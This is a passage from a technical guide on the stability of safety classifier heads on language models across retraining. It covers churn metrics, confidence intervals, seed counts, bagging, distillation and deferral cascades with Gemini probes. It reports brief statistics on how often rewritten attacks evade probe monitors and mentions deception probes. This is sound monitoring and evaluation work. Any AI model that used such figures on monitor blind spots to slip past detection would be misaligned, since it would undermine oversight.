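Correcting for chance agreement matters most for detectors that rarely flag inputs. Two runs of the earlier detector that flags 0.1% of traffic agree on 99.94% of inputs, but their κ is only 0.72. When flags are this rare, κ is nearly the share of one run's flags that the other run repeats. κ also depends on the mix of inputs. Khatri's κ was 0.941 where 2.76% of verdicts changed, on test sets in which both verdicts were common. If a detector flagged only 5% of its traffic, the same rate of change would give a κ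 of 0.71.

All four runs let input D through, so counting flips would miss that its average is only 1.8 standard deviations below the threshold. Under the normal model, about 4% of runs would flag it, and two runs would disagree about it 7% of the time. Miller and Blume measure spread by the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of an input's predicted probabilities. For a detector with a high threshold, logits are a better scale than probabilities, because a range of one logit covers 0.24 in probability around 0.5 but only 0.01 around 0.99.

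On a full evaluation set, the team can group inputs by the incumbent's margin and compute the flip rate in each group. If all inputs had the same spread, the flip rate would fall as the margin grows, as the earlier formula for a single observed score predicts. A rate much higher than predicted at large margins would mean that some inputs there have an unusually large spread.

### Self-consistency

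Churn describes a pair of runs, while self-consistency describes one input. If $K_1$ of $K$ runs flag the input and $K_0$ pass it, the estimate that *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* uses is

$$1-\frac{2K_0K_1}{K(K-1)}$$

This is the share of pairs of runs that agree. In the table, it is 0.5 for input B and 0.33 for input C. Miller and Blume's "decision flip rate" is one minus this share, and the weighted average of the flip rate over inputs is the average churn.

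If an input is equally likely to get either verdict after retraining, its true self-consistency is 0.5. An estimate from four runs can only be 0.33, 0.5 or 1. Such estimates are right on average but very rough for any one input, which is one reason *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* trains 101 models on bootstrap samples.

Its results show why reports should plot the whole distribution of self-consistency. For random forests that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, about half of the test cases had self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5. The average can be the same whether a few verdicts are nearly random or many are slightly unstable, and the two problems need different remedies. Self-consistency also doesn't measure correctness, so input D scores a perfect 1 even though every run misses the attack.

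### Intervals that resample runs

The six pairs in the table are not six independent measurements, because each run takes part in three of them. Leaving out run 2 reduces average churn from 23.3% to 13.3%, and leaving out any other run raises it to 26.7%. A method called the jackknife turns these changes into a standard error. If $C_{-k}$ is the churn without run $k$ and $\bar C$ is the average of these values,

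$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(C_{-k}-\bar C\right)^2$$

The result is 10 percentage points. Treating the six pairs as independent would give about 6. This mistake usually gets worse with more runs, since ten runs make 45 pairs.

Alternatively, the team can use the bootstrap, which means drawing $K$ runs with replacement, recomputing churn, and repeating this perhaps a thousand times to see how much the result varies. The team must leave out pairs of a run with its own copy, because these always agree. With ten runs, such pairs would make up a tenth of all pairs on average and bias churn downwards. In a crossed design, heads that share a seed or a data sample are not independent, so the team should resample whole seeds and whole samples.

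An interval computed by resampling only the runs applies to the inputs in the evaluation set. To make a claim about future traffic, the team should also resample the inputs, treating near-copies of the same prompt as one group.

### Own thresholds and matched thresholds

The team first compares the heads with each at its own threshold, because those settings produce the verdicts users see. To find out why verdicts changed, the team then sets the thresholds so that every head has the same false positive rate and compares them again.

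In the table, runs 1, 2 and 3 each flag one of the three harmless inputs, while run 4 flags two, B and C. Raising run 4's threshold by 0.3 stops it from flagging C, so its decisions match those of runs 1 and 3. Average churn falls from 23.3% to 20%.

All the remaining flips involve run 2 and come from a change in ranking. Run 2 scores C above B, while the other runs score B above C, so no threshold would make run 2 flag B and pass C.

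Matching the thresholds requires a much larger sample of harmless inputs, separate from the one used to set the original thresholds, or the matching will add its own errors. If churn almost disappears once the heads have the same false-positive rate, it came from either the data used to set the original thresholds or a shift in all the scores together. If churn hardly changes, the heads rank inputs near the threshold differently.

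### What the flips do

A flip can correct an error or create one, and an extra missed attack usually does more harm than an extra false alarm. The team therefore has to label the inputs that flipped. It doesn't need to label the rest, because inputs that both heads classify the same way can't affect the difference in their error counts. The sample of 10,000 described above would need about 700 labels for each pair of heads.

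At least two people should label each input without seeing either head's verdict. Inputs they disagree on go into a separate group, since neither verdict is clearly wrong. After a policy change, the labels should follow the new policy and both heads should be compared with them, so that an intended change counts as a correction.

The table divides the 11,300 flips per million inputs from the earlier example, using invented numbers.

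| Agreed label | Newly flagged | Newly released |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 (corrected misses) | 90 (new misses) |
| Harmless | 4,000 (new false alarms) | 4,300 (corrected false alarms) |
| Disputed | 1,500 | 1,350 |

On inputs with agreed labels, the new head corrects 4,360 errors and makes 4,090 new ones. This is a net reduction of 270 errors per million inputs, which raises accuracy by 0.027 percentage points. But the new head misses 30 more attacks than the old one. If the traffic contains 1,000 attacks per million inputs, the detection rate has fallen by 3 percentage points.

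Such a table compares two particular heads. If another run of the new recipe might catch 30 more attacks than the old head instead, the table is weak evidence about the recipe. The team should therefore make the same table for several runs before it attributes the change to new data or a new design.

### Small test sets

A small test set can make a stable head look unstable. In a replication of published deception probes on smaller open models, one dataset contained 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues. When the researcher split the data at random into training and test sets, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. The test set had only about 17 honest dialogues, so a single one scoring above every deceptive dialogue could lower AUROC by 1/17, or about 0.06.

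If the test set also had about 41 deceptive dialogues, a standard approximation gives AUROC a standard error of about 0.03. Even if the probe never changed, its AUROC could then easily range by 0.09 across several random test sets. The training data also changed with each split, so the probe probably did vary somewhat, but we can't tell how much from the range.

The researcher switched to five-fold cross-validation, in which each dialogue is in the test set once. This uses all 84 honest dialogues, and for the same numbers the standard error falls to about 0.014. But each dialogue still gets only one verdict, so there are no flips to count. Repeating the procedure with new seeds and the same folds would give each dialogue several verdicts.

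Keeping the test set fixed removes this problem from comparisons between runs. It doesn't show whether differences in accuracy would persist on new inputs. For that, Jordan gives an unbiased estimate of the distribution-wise variance described earlier:

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(V-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $V$ is the variance between runs of the error rate on $n$ test inputs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get input $i$ wrong. If accuracy on 400 inputs has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, $V$ is 0.0001. If $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$ averages 0.03, independent errors account for 0.03/400, or 0.000075, of that variance. Subtracting this leaves 0.000025, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. With only a few runs, the estimates of $\varepsilon_i$ are too rough for this correction to be reliable.

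### How many runs

The number of runs needed depends on what the team wants to know. The table gives approximate errors for a single input, assuming independent runs and, in the second column, normally distributed scores.

| Runs | Relative error of the score's standard deviation | Error in the flagged share, for an input flagged in half of all runs | Chance of seeing any disagreement, for an input flagged in 5% of runs |
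|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 25 points | 19% |
| 10 | 24% | 16 points | 40% |
| 20 | 16% | 11 points | 64% |
| 50 | 10% | 7 points | 92% |
| 100 | 7% | 5 points | 99% |

Ten runs are often enough to estimate average churn, because errors on different inputs partly cancel. If all the scores move together, the errors don't cancel, and the churn estimate from ten runs has a relative error of about 24%. It takes 50 or more runs to find the individual inputs whose decisions flip only occasionally.

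Variance components estimated from only a few units can be nearly useless. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well a safety ranking of five language models would carry over to other benchmarks and to other software around the models. The reliability estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88.

For comparing two recipes trained on the same seeds, Reveron-Fonseca uses a standard formula for the number of seeds:

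$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V_d}{\delta^2}$$

$V_d$ is the variance across seeds of the difference between the recipes, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If the difference in detection rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds, a team that wants to detect a difference of 2 points needs 18 seeds.

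In the grid world, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points took 11 seeds for success rates but 93 for the share of agents that passed the yes-or-no test. A short pilot is therefore useful before a team decides how many seeds to run.

More runs can't make up for too few test inputs. Estimating the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 points took 21 seeds for the 64 test maps alone, but 178 for a claim that also covered new maps. No number of seeds would have been enough to estimate the success rate of the agents without memory that precisely on new maps. A safety team with 64 known attacks has the same problem and should focus on collecting more attacks.

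## How to reduce variation between retraining runs

Most remedies reduce only one source of variation, so the team should measure how much each source contributes before choosing a remedy. For example, removing seed noise does little for a classifier whose decisions change mainly because of new data.

### Removing the effect of the seed

The simplest remedy is a linear head with an L2 penalty, which has a single optimum on any training set. The team starts the weights at zero and trains until the gradient is close to zero. A standard logistic regression solver, run on saved features, does this better than a fixed number of Adam steps. The team can check the result by training again from random weights and comparing the scores. If the scores differ noticeably, training stopped too early or the penalty is too weak.

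This takes almost no compute but may reduce accuracy. The best nonlinear Gemini probes had less than half the test loss of the mean linear probe.

It also makes the head repeatable only on the same data. In the crossed-design example, removing the seed's effect would reduce the score variance from 0.14 to 0.10 and churn by 15%, if the data's contribution stayed the same.

Reusing one seed for a nonlinear head helps even less, as that example showed. Choosing the best seed doesn't stabilise successive releases either. Trying 100 seeds for each Gemini probe gave somewhat better probes, but the next release would need a new sweep, and the best probe from it could classify borderline inputs quite differently. Choosing among seeds is mainly useful for rejecting failed runs.

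Some methods reduce seed noise by changing the training labels. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) softens each label using neighbouring examples, and often beats other methods when the data and the network design stay the same. Methods of this kind work less well for updates. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, tested several of them on networks that received new data, and a method designed for updates usually left much less churn. (This is a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who compared disagreement with error rates.)

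### Averaging several heads

A team can also train $K$ heads and average their scores. For linear heads, this is the same as averaging the weights:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(w_k^\top\phi+b_k\right)=\bar w^\top\phi+\bar b$$

The team deploys one head with the averaged weights $\bar w$ and averaged constant $\bar b$, so serving takes no more compute than using a single retrained head. This head gives the average of the individual heads' logits, but not the average of their probabilities. If two heads give an input logits of 5 and −3, the average logit is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73, while the average of the two probabilities is 0.52.

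If the heads' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $K$ heads has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt K$. Averaging four heads therefore halves the standard deviation and also halves churn, which in the earlier example falls from 11,300 flips per million inputs to about 5,600. Halving churn again takes sixteen heads in total.

Averaging several heads gives the full benefit only when both the old and new versions are averages. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) rejects ensembles for models already in service for this reason. Replacing a single head with an average of four still causes 21% less churn than replacing it with another single head, because the variance of the change in score is $1.25\sigma^2$ instead of $2\sigma^2$.

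Independence is the harder condition to meet. Heads trained on the same data with different seeds share the errors caused by that data. In the crossed-design example, averaging four seeds on one sample reduces the variance only from 0.14 to 0.11 and reduces churn by 11%. Splitting the data into four parts makes the errors independent, but each linear head then has about four times the variance, so their average is no more stable than one head trained on all the data.

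For nonlinear heads, the team must average scores, not weights. The two heads from the four-corner example, $|x_1+x_2|-1$ and $1-|x_1-x_2|$, both fit their training data, and so does the average of their scores. But the first head adds its hidden units' outputs and the second subtracts them, so averaging the weights cancels the output layer, and the resulting head scores every input 0. Averaging scores requires running all $K$ heads, but this takes little compute compared with running the language model beneath them.

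Averaging also can't stabilize the decision on an input whose mean score is at the threshold. At the centre of the square, for example, the two heads score −1 and +1, so their average is exactly 0. The decision on such an input still differs between half of all pairs of releases, however many heads the team averages.

### Reducing the effect of new data

The chemistry study by Prastalo and Jablonka has the most complete comparison of remedies for this source of variation. Its nine datasets each have 304 to 4,658 training examples, mostly molecules labelled for properties such as toxicity. The researchers retrained with each method ten times, each time on fresh bootstraps of the same pool, and compared all 45 pairs of results on a fixed test set. Ordinary training produced the 8.0% to 21.8% churn reported earlier.

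The table gives the relative change in churn compared with ordinary training.

| Method | Median of nine datasets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One network, averaged over random dropout | +2% | −7% to +13% |
| Five networks on one bootstrap | −3% | −21% to +3% |
| Two networks on two bootstraps | −24% | −45% to −17% |
| Five networks on five bootstraps | −47% | −54% to −40% |
| Twin-bootstrap | −65% | −93% to −16% |

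Averaging networks trained on different bootstraps (bagging) reduced churn on every dataset without lowering accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap changed churn by at most 0.6 percentage points on eight of the nine datasets and helped only on the ninth. The paper describes its main results as averages over three random splits of the data, but they appear to come from only one. Across all three splits, bagging with five networks cut churn by 35% to 62%.

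Prastalo and Jablonka propose twin-bootstrap training, which trains two networks together on different bootstrap samples of the training data. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between their predicted probabilities, and the deployed model averages the two. This takes about twice as much compute as training one network. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, but by 7.1 on one dataset, where the penalty was too strong.

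The results for bagging may not carry over to real updates. If bootstraps of one pool give independent errors, averaging two networks should cut churn by 29% and averaging five should cut it by 55%, which is close to what the study found. But a real update also changes the pool, and bagging can't remove an error that comes from the pool and is shared by all the bootstraps. The comparison also favours bagging, because five bootstraps together contain about 99% of the pool, while the five networks that share one bootstrap train on only 63% of it.

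The earlier theory predicts no gain from bagging a linear head. If one head trained on the whole pool has variance $\sigma^2$ across fresh pools, a bagged head has variance of about $\sigma^2(1+1/K)$, because bootstrapping adds noise. Nonlinear heads may still benefit, since a small change in the data can send a single network to a different solution. The study did not compare models trained on separate pools, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

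A very strong twin-bootstrap penalty would force two linear heads to give the same scores, which amounts to training one head on both bootstrap samples. For linear heads, it should therefore have little advantage over ordinary training on the full data.

### How far the chemistry results apply to safety heads

Like a safety head, the network in these experiments takes fixed features as input and chooses between two classes. The datasets are also about as large as the 3,200 prompts used for the Gemini probes. But with a typical input of 2,048 features, the network has about 590,000 weights, trained from scratch on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. A penalised linear head on the same features would have about 2,000 weights and one optimum. The experiments also took the most likely class as the verdict, so they did not test strict thresholds.

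Two further experiments used pretrained models, which are closer to the models that safety heads are attached to. The first fine-tuned ChemBERTa, a language model for chemical formulas, on six of the datasets. Churn was lower than for the small networks on four datasets, about the same on one, and much higher on the smallest (27.8% compared with 16.8%). Twin-bootstrap training reduced ChemBERTa's accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points at the penalty strength chosen for the small networks. A penalty 30 times weaker kept accuracy within two points and cut churn by 9% to 76%.

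The second experiment used an image network on bird photographs. The weaker penalty reduced churn from 11.1% to 5.0%, and accuracy hardly changed. Twin-bootstrap training can therefore work with pretrained models, but a team would have to retune the penalty for its own head. Fine-tuning changed ChemBERTa's features as well as its head, so these results don't show the effect of retraining the head alone.

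### Stronger penalties and better coverage

In theory, a stronger L2 penalty should make a linear head less sensitive to its training sample. Prastalo and Jablonka varied weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.1 on three datasets and saw no detectable change in churn. Their training was short, though, so this is weak evidence about a penalised head trained to convergence. With their learning rate of 0.001 and about 480 steps on one of the datasets, even the strongest weight decay would by itself shrink a weight by only 5%.

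New labels help most where the training data says little. For a linear head with a weak penalty and a roughly correct logistic model, adding $n$ examples with the same features as an input reduces the variance of its score to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1+n\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the head assigns to the input. The earlier request for attack code in a rare language had a mean score of 3.0, a $\sigma$ of 2.0 and a 12% chance of flipping. Twenty similar labelled examples would reduce $\sigma$ to 0.93 and the chance of a flip to about 0.1%, if the mean score stayed the same.

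The team can find such inputs by training a second head on a bootstrap sample and looking for the largest differences in score. Prastalo and Jablonka tested a similar method for choosing which predictions a person should review. With one extra retraining, the 30% of test cases with the most disagreement contained 48% to 83% of all flips, depending on the dataset. (The paper's summary gives 58% to 100%, but that range requires all ten retrainings.) People could not review 30% of a busy service's traffic, so for a safety detector the ranking is more useful for choosing a few hundred inputs to label.

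### Tying the new head to the incumbent

The methods above are meant to make every run more stable. A team can instead train the new head to score examples more like the current head does. This reduces the number of decisions that change between releases, but it also carries chance quirks from the current head's training into later versions.

The weakest way to tie a new model to the old one is a warm start, in which training begins from the old weights. A warm start doesn't change the final result for a penalised linear head trained to convergence. For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues found mixed results. They trained an incumbent network on 1,000 examples and a new one on those plus 1,000 more, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset. Warm-started networks were less accurate than networks trained from scratch on nine of 12 image datasets and two of 12 tabular ones. On the other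 ten tabular datasets, warm starts reduced churn on seven and increased it on three.

Adding a penalty $\gamma\lVert w-w_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2$ to the loss ties the new head more strongly to the old one. None of the studies discussed here tested this for safety heads, but the earlier analysis of the L2 penalty shows how it would behave. With $\gamma=0.001$, no other penalty and $c=0.1$ as before, the new head moves 98% of the way from the old weights to the new data's estimate along a direction with a coverage of 1, but only 5% of the way where coverage is 0.001. This keeps the head steady where the new data is least informative, but it also preserves old mistakes about rare attacks. If each release closes 5% of the gap, about 60% of the original error remains after ten releases. The method also requires unchanged features, because the old weights don't apply to a new language model's activations.

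Distillation avoids that requirement by using the incumbent's predictions instead of its weights. Let $t$ be 1 for a harmful training example and 0 for a harmless one, and let $g(x)$ be the incumbent's probability. The new head trains on the target

$$(1-\omega)\,t+\omega\,g(x)$$

where $\omega$ sets the strength of the tie. Jiang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss under a limit on how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the optimum is

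$$h^*(x)=(1-\omega)\,p(x)+\omega\,g(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the true probability of harm. The limit applies to changes in probability and not to flips, so it also holds back changes far from the threshold that would alter no verdict.

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, distillation reduced churn by 28% to 44% on the image datasets and by 20% to 80% on 11 of the 12 tabular datasets, with accuracy at least as high as after ordinary retraining. On the twelfth, churn fell from 48% to 2%. Churn of 48% between two-class networks is close to what random guessing would give, so the incumbent was nearly useless and copying it did not lower accuracy. They also chose $\omega$ using the test results, which probably makes the reported gains slightly larger than a team should expect.

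The formula for the optimum implies that old errors can persist across several releases. Suppose an attack has a 0.95 true probability of being harmful, the incumbent gives it 0.10, and the detector flags inputs above 0.9. With $\omega=0.5$, successive releases give it 0.53, 0.74, 0.84, 0.90 (just under the threshold) and 0.92. The detector therefore misses the attack in four more releases, even though the training data for each release shows that it is probably harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the first new release would catch it.

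Cormier and colleagues try to avoid this by using the incumbent's score only on training examples that it classified correctly. On the others, the method trains towards a weakened version of the true label. They tested three learning algorithms on three datasets, with an update that added a quarter more examples and a few new features. Churn fell in all nine combinations, by 14% to 46%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary retraining.

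Lower churn sometimes made an improvement easier to confirm and sometimes made it harder. For a support vector machine trained on Twitter data, the chance that labelling 100 changed verdicts would show the new model to be better rose from 42% to 87%. For a random forest on the same data, it fell from 42% to 16%, because tying the new model to the old one had prevented more good changes than bad ones. Churn fell in both cases, so counting changed verdicts alone would have made both updates look successful.

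Jiang and colleagues compared distillation with an adapted version of this selective method, and distillation had lower churn on all 24 datasets in their main results. Part of the reason is that a single label doesn't show how uncertain a case is. If similar inputs are harmful 45% of the time, an incumbent that scores them 0.45 is right, but the selective method would ignore its score on every harmful example. The selective method does have a safety advantage, because it doesn't train the new head to repeat mistakes the team has already labelled.

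Tying each update to the one before need not reduce accuracy. Cormier and colleagues ran chains of 30 tied updates, and average accuracy at the end was slightly higher than without ties. A much stronger tie reduced accuracy sharply. After a change in labelling policy, the team should remove the tie at least for the relabelled examples, because the incumbent's scores still reflect the old policy.

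### Combining the old and new heads

Adam and colleagues let the new model train without constraints and keep both models running. In the simplest version, the system uses the new model's answer if the new model is more confident, and the old model's answer otherwise. This can't turn more correct verdicts into errors than switching fully to the new model would. They also prove that the combination is at least as accurate as the new model if both models and the combination are perfectly calibrated. They report lower churn than with distillation or ensembles.

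For a detector with two verdicts and a threshold of 0, this rule gives the same verdicts as averaging the two logits, since the score further from 0 determines the sign of the sum. If the heads are linear and the features haven't changed, the team can average the heads' weights and deploy a single head. Its score then moves half as far from the incumbent's as the retrained head's does, which halves churn.

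If the team does this at every release, using independent data each time, churn between releases eventually falls by 59%. Each release halves any old error, so an eighth of it remains after three releases. An incumbent that is confidently wrong can override a correct new head, so calibration matters here too.

### Recalibrating the threshold

Without changing the head, a team can reset the threshold after each retraining to give the same false positive rate as before. This corrects any shift that affects all scores equally. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.3 logits and noisy scores, resetting the threshold would reduce the flips only from about 12,200 to 11,300 per million inputs. But it would balance the numbers of newly flagged and newly released inputs, which would otherwise have a ratio of about three to one.

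Recalibration needs a large sample. With 100,000 harmless inputs instead of 10,000, the standard deviation of the strict detector's threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.1 logits, and churn falls from about 670 to 575 flips per million. Using the same sample for every release also helps, because the old and new thresholds then share much of their sampling error. The team still has to refresh the sample when its traffic changes.

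When the team sets the threshold for a retrained detector, it should match the previous false positive rate rather than the previous share of all traffic flagged. If attacks double and the team keeps the flagged share constant, the threshold rises even though more inputs should be flagged.

Customers who write their own rules on top of published scores need the scores to stay stable as well as the verdicts. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, a blog post by the fraud-score vendor Sift, reports that most customers use its scores in ways that are sensitive to shifts in the score distribution. To keep scores stable for these customers, the provider can use the map from scores to false positive rates described earlier.

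### Abstaining when heads disagree

Black, Leino and Fredrikson proposed selective ensembles in 2022. A selective ensemble gives a verdict only if its members agree clearly enough. As Prastalo and Jablonka describe it, the ensemble abstains when a hypothesis test can't confirm that its members' verdict is consistent.

With ten heads and a 5% significance level, for example, a simple two-sided test requires at least nine heads to agree. If each head is equally likely to flag or pass an input, the ensemble reaches a verdict only 2% of the time, and two independently trained ensembles would give opposite verdicts about once in 4,000 cases.

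A reviewer still has to decide the cases where the ensemble abstains. If 16% of heads flag an input, the ensemble abstains on it about half the time, so the same input may get an automatic verdict in one release and go to a reviewer in the next.

The method also detects only the variation among the ensemble's own members. Black and colleagues vary the models but keep the dataset fixed. Ten penalised linear heads trained to convergence on one dataset would always agree, so the ensemble would never abstain. A team with linear heads should therefore train each member on a different bootstrap sample of the data. The ensemble can then catch unusual inputs whose scores are far from the threshold but vary widely between runs.

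### Deferral bands and the Gemini cascade

A deferral band is simpler because it needs only one head. The service decides automatically when a score is far from the threshold, and sends inputs with scores near the threshold to a stronger model or a person. Suppose again that $\sigma$ is 0.5 logits and that 2% of traffic falls in each one-logit interval near the threshold. A band of 1.5 logits on each side then defers 6% of traffic. If an input's mean score lies outside the band, it is at least $3\sigma$ from the threshold, and the chance that two heads put the input on opposite sides of the threshold is at most 0.27%.

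Two releases will almost never give opposite automatic verdicts, because the score would have to jump across the whole band. But each edge of the band now acts as a threshold. About 2.3% of inputs (22,600 per million) cross an edge and move between automatic decision and review. Their verdicts change only if the reviewer disagrees with the head.

At 1.5 logits from a threshold of 0, a calibrated head is wrong about 18% of the time. With a perfect reviewer, about 4,100 verdicts per million would still change, down from 11,300 without a band. A wider band reduces this further but requires more review. It does not protect inputs with an unusually large $\sigma$, such as the rare-language attack request, which has a mean score of 3.0.

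Six percent of a large service's traffic is too much for people to review, so another model usually reviews it. A strict detector sends less traffic for review. If it flags 0.1% of traffic and the density of scores falls by a factor of $e$ per logit, the same band contains about 0.43% of traffic.

Kramár and colleagues tested this arrangement, called a cascade, with their Gemini probes. They compared a symmetric band with a more general version with two separately chosen cutoffs. The system allows inputs that score below the lower cutoff, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. They set the cutoffs using validation data.

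Deferring 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the confidence intervals were wide and overlapped for most settings. Beyond a certain point, deferring more inputs raised the error rate. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Since 8% is about a twelfth, the fiftieth must refer to a setting that defers fewer or shorter inputs.

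The reviewer did worse than the selected probe on some kinds of input. Used alone, Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions like the one about Equifax, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Flash did better on attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, missing 20.7% compared with the probe's 42.5%. A band that sends mostly harmless security questions to Flash could therefore increase false alarms, so a team should test the reviewer on inputs from its own band.

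Kramár and colleagues measured the cascade's errors, but not how often its decisions changed between retrainings. They chose the cutoffs for accuracy and cost, so the best cutoffs for stability might be different. A prompted reviewer's verdicts also vary between calls. Saving its verdict on each deferred input prevents this when the exact input is repeated, but not when it is reworded.

### Which remedies to try first

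The team should begin with the fixes that take little effort and are unlikely to preserve old errors. If a linear head is accurate enough, the team should train a penalised one from zero weights to convergence. It should also set the threshold on a large sample of harmless examples that it reuses across releases. It should then measure churn again, separating the churn caused by random seeds from the churn caused by changes in the data.

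If the detector needs a nonlinear head and its decisions still vary with the random seed, the next step is to average the scores of four or five heads. Training each head on a different bootstrap sample (bagging) may also reduce the effect of new data. If a linear head's decisions change mostly because of changes in the training data, labelling the inputs whose scores vary most is a better use of effort than bagging.

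The next option to try is a deferral band, provided the reviewer is more accurate than the head on inputs in the band. It may be worth trying earlier if the detector already has human review or a second model.

Tying the new head to the old one should be the last method tried, because it reduces churn partly by keeping the old head's mistakes. A weak tie is reasonable when the old head works well and the update is routine. The team should still label the examples whose verdicts would have changed without the tie, and check how many of those changes would have been corrections. If the team is retraining because of a new policy or a serious missed attack, it should train the new head without a tie.
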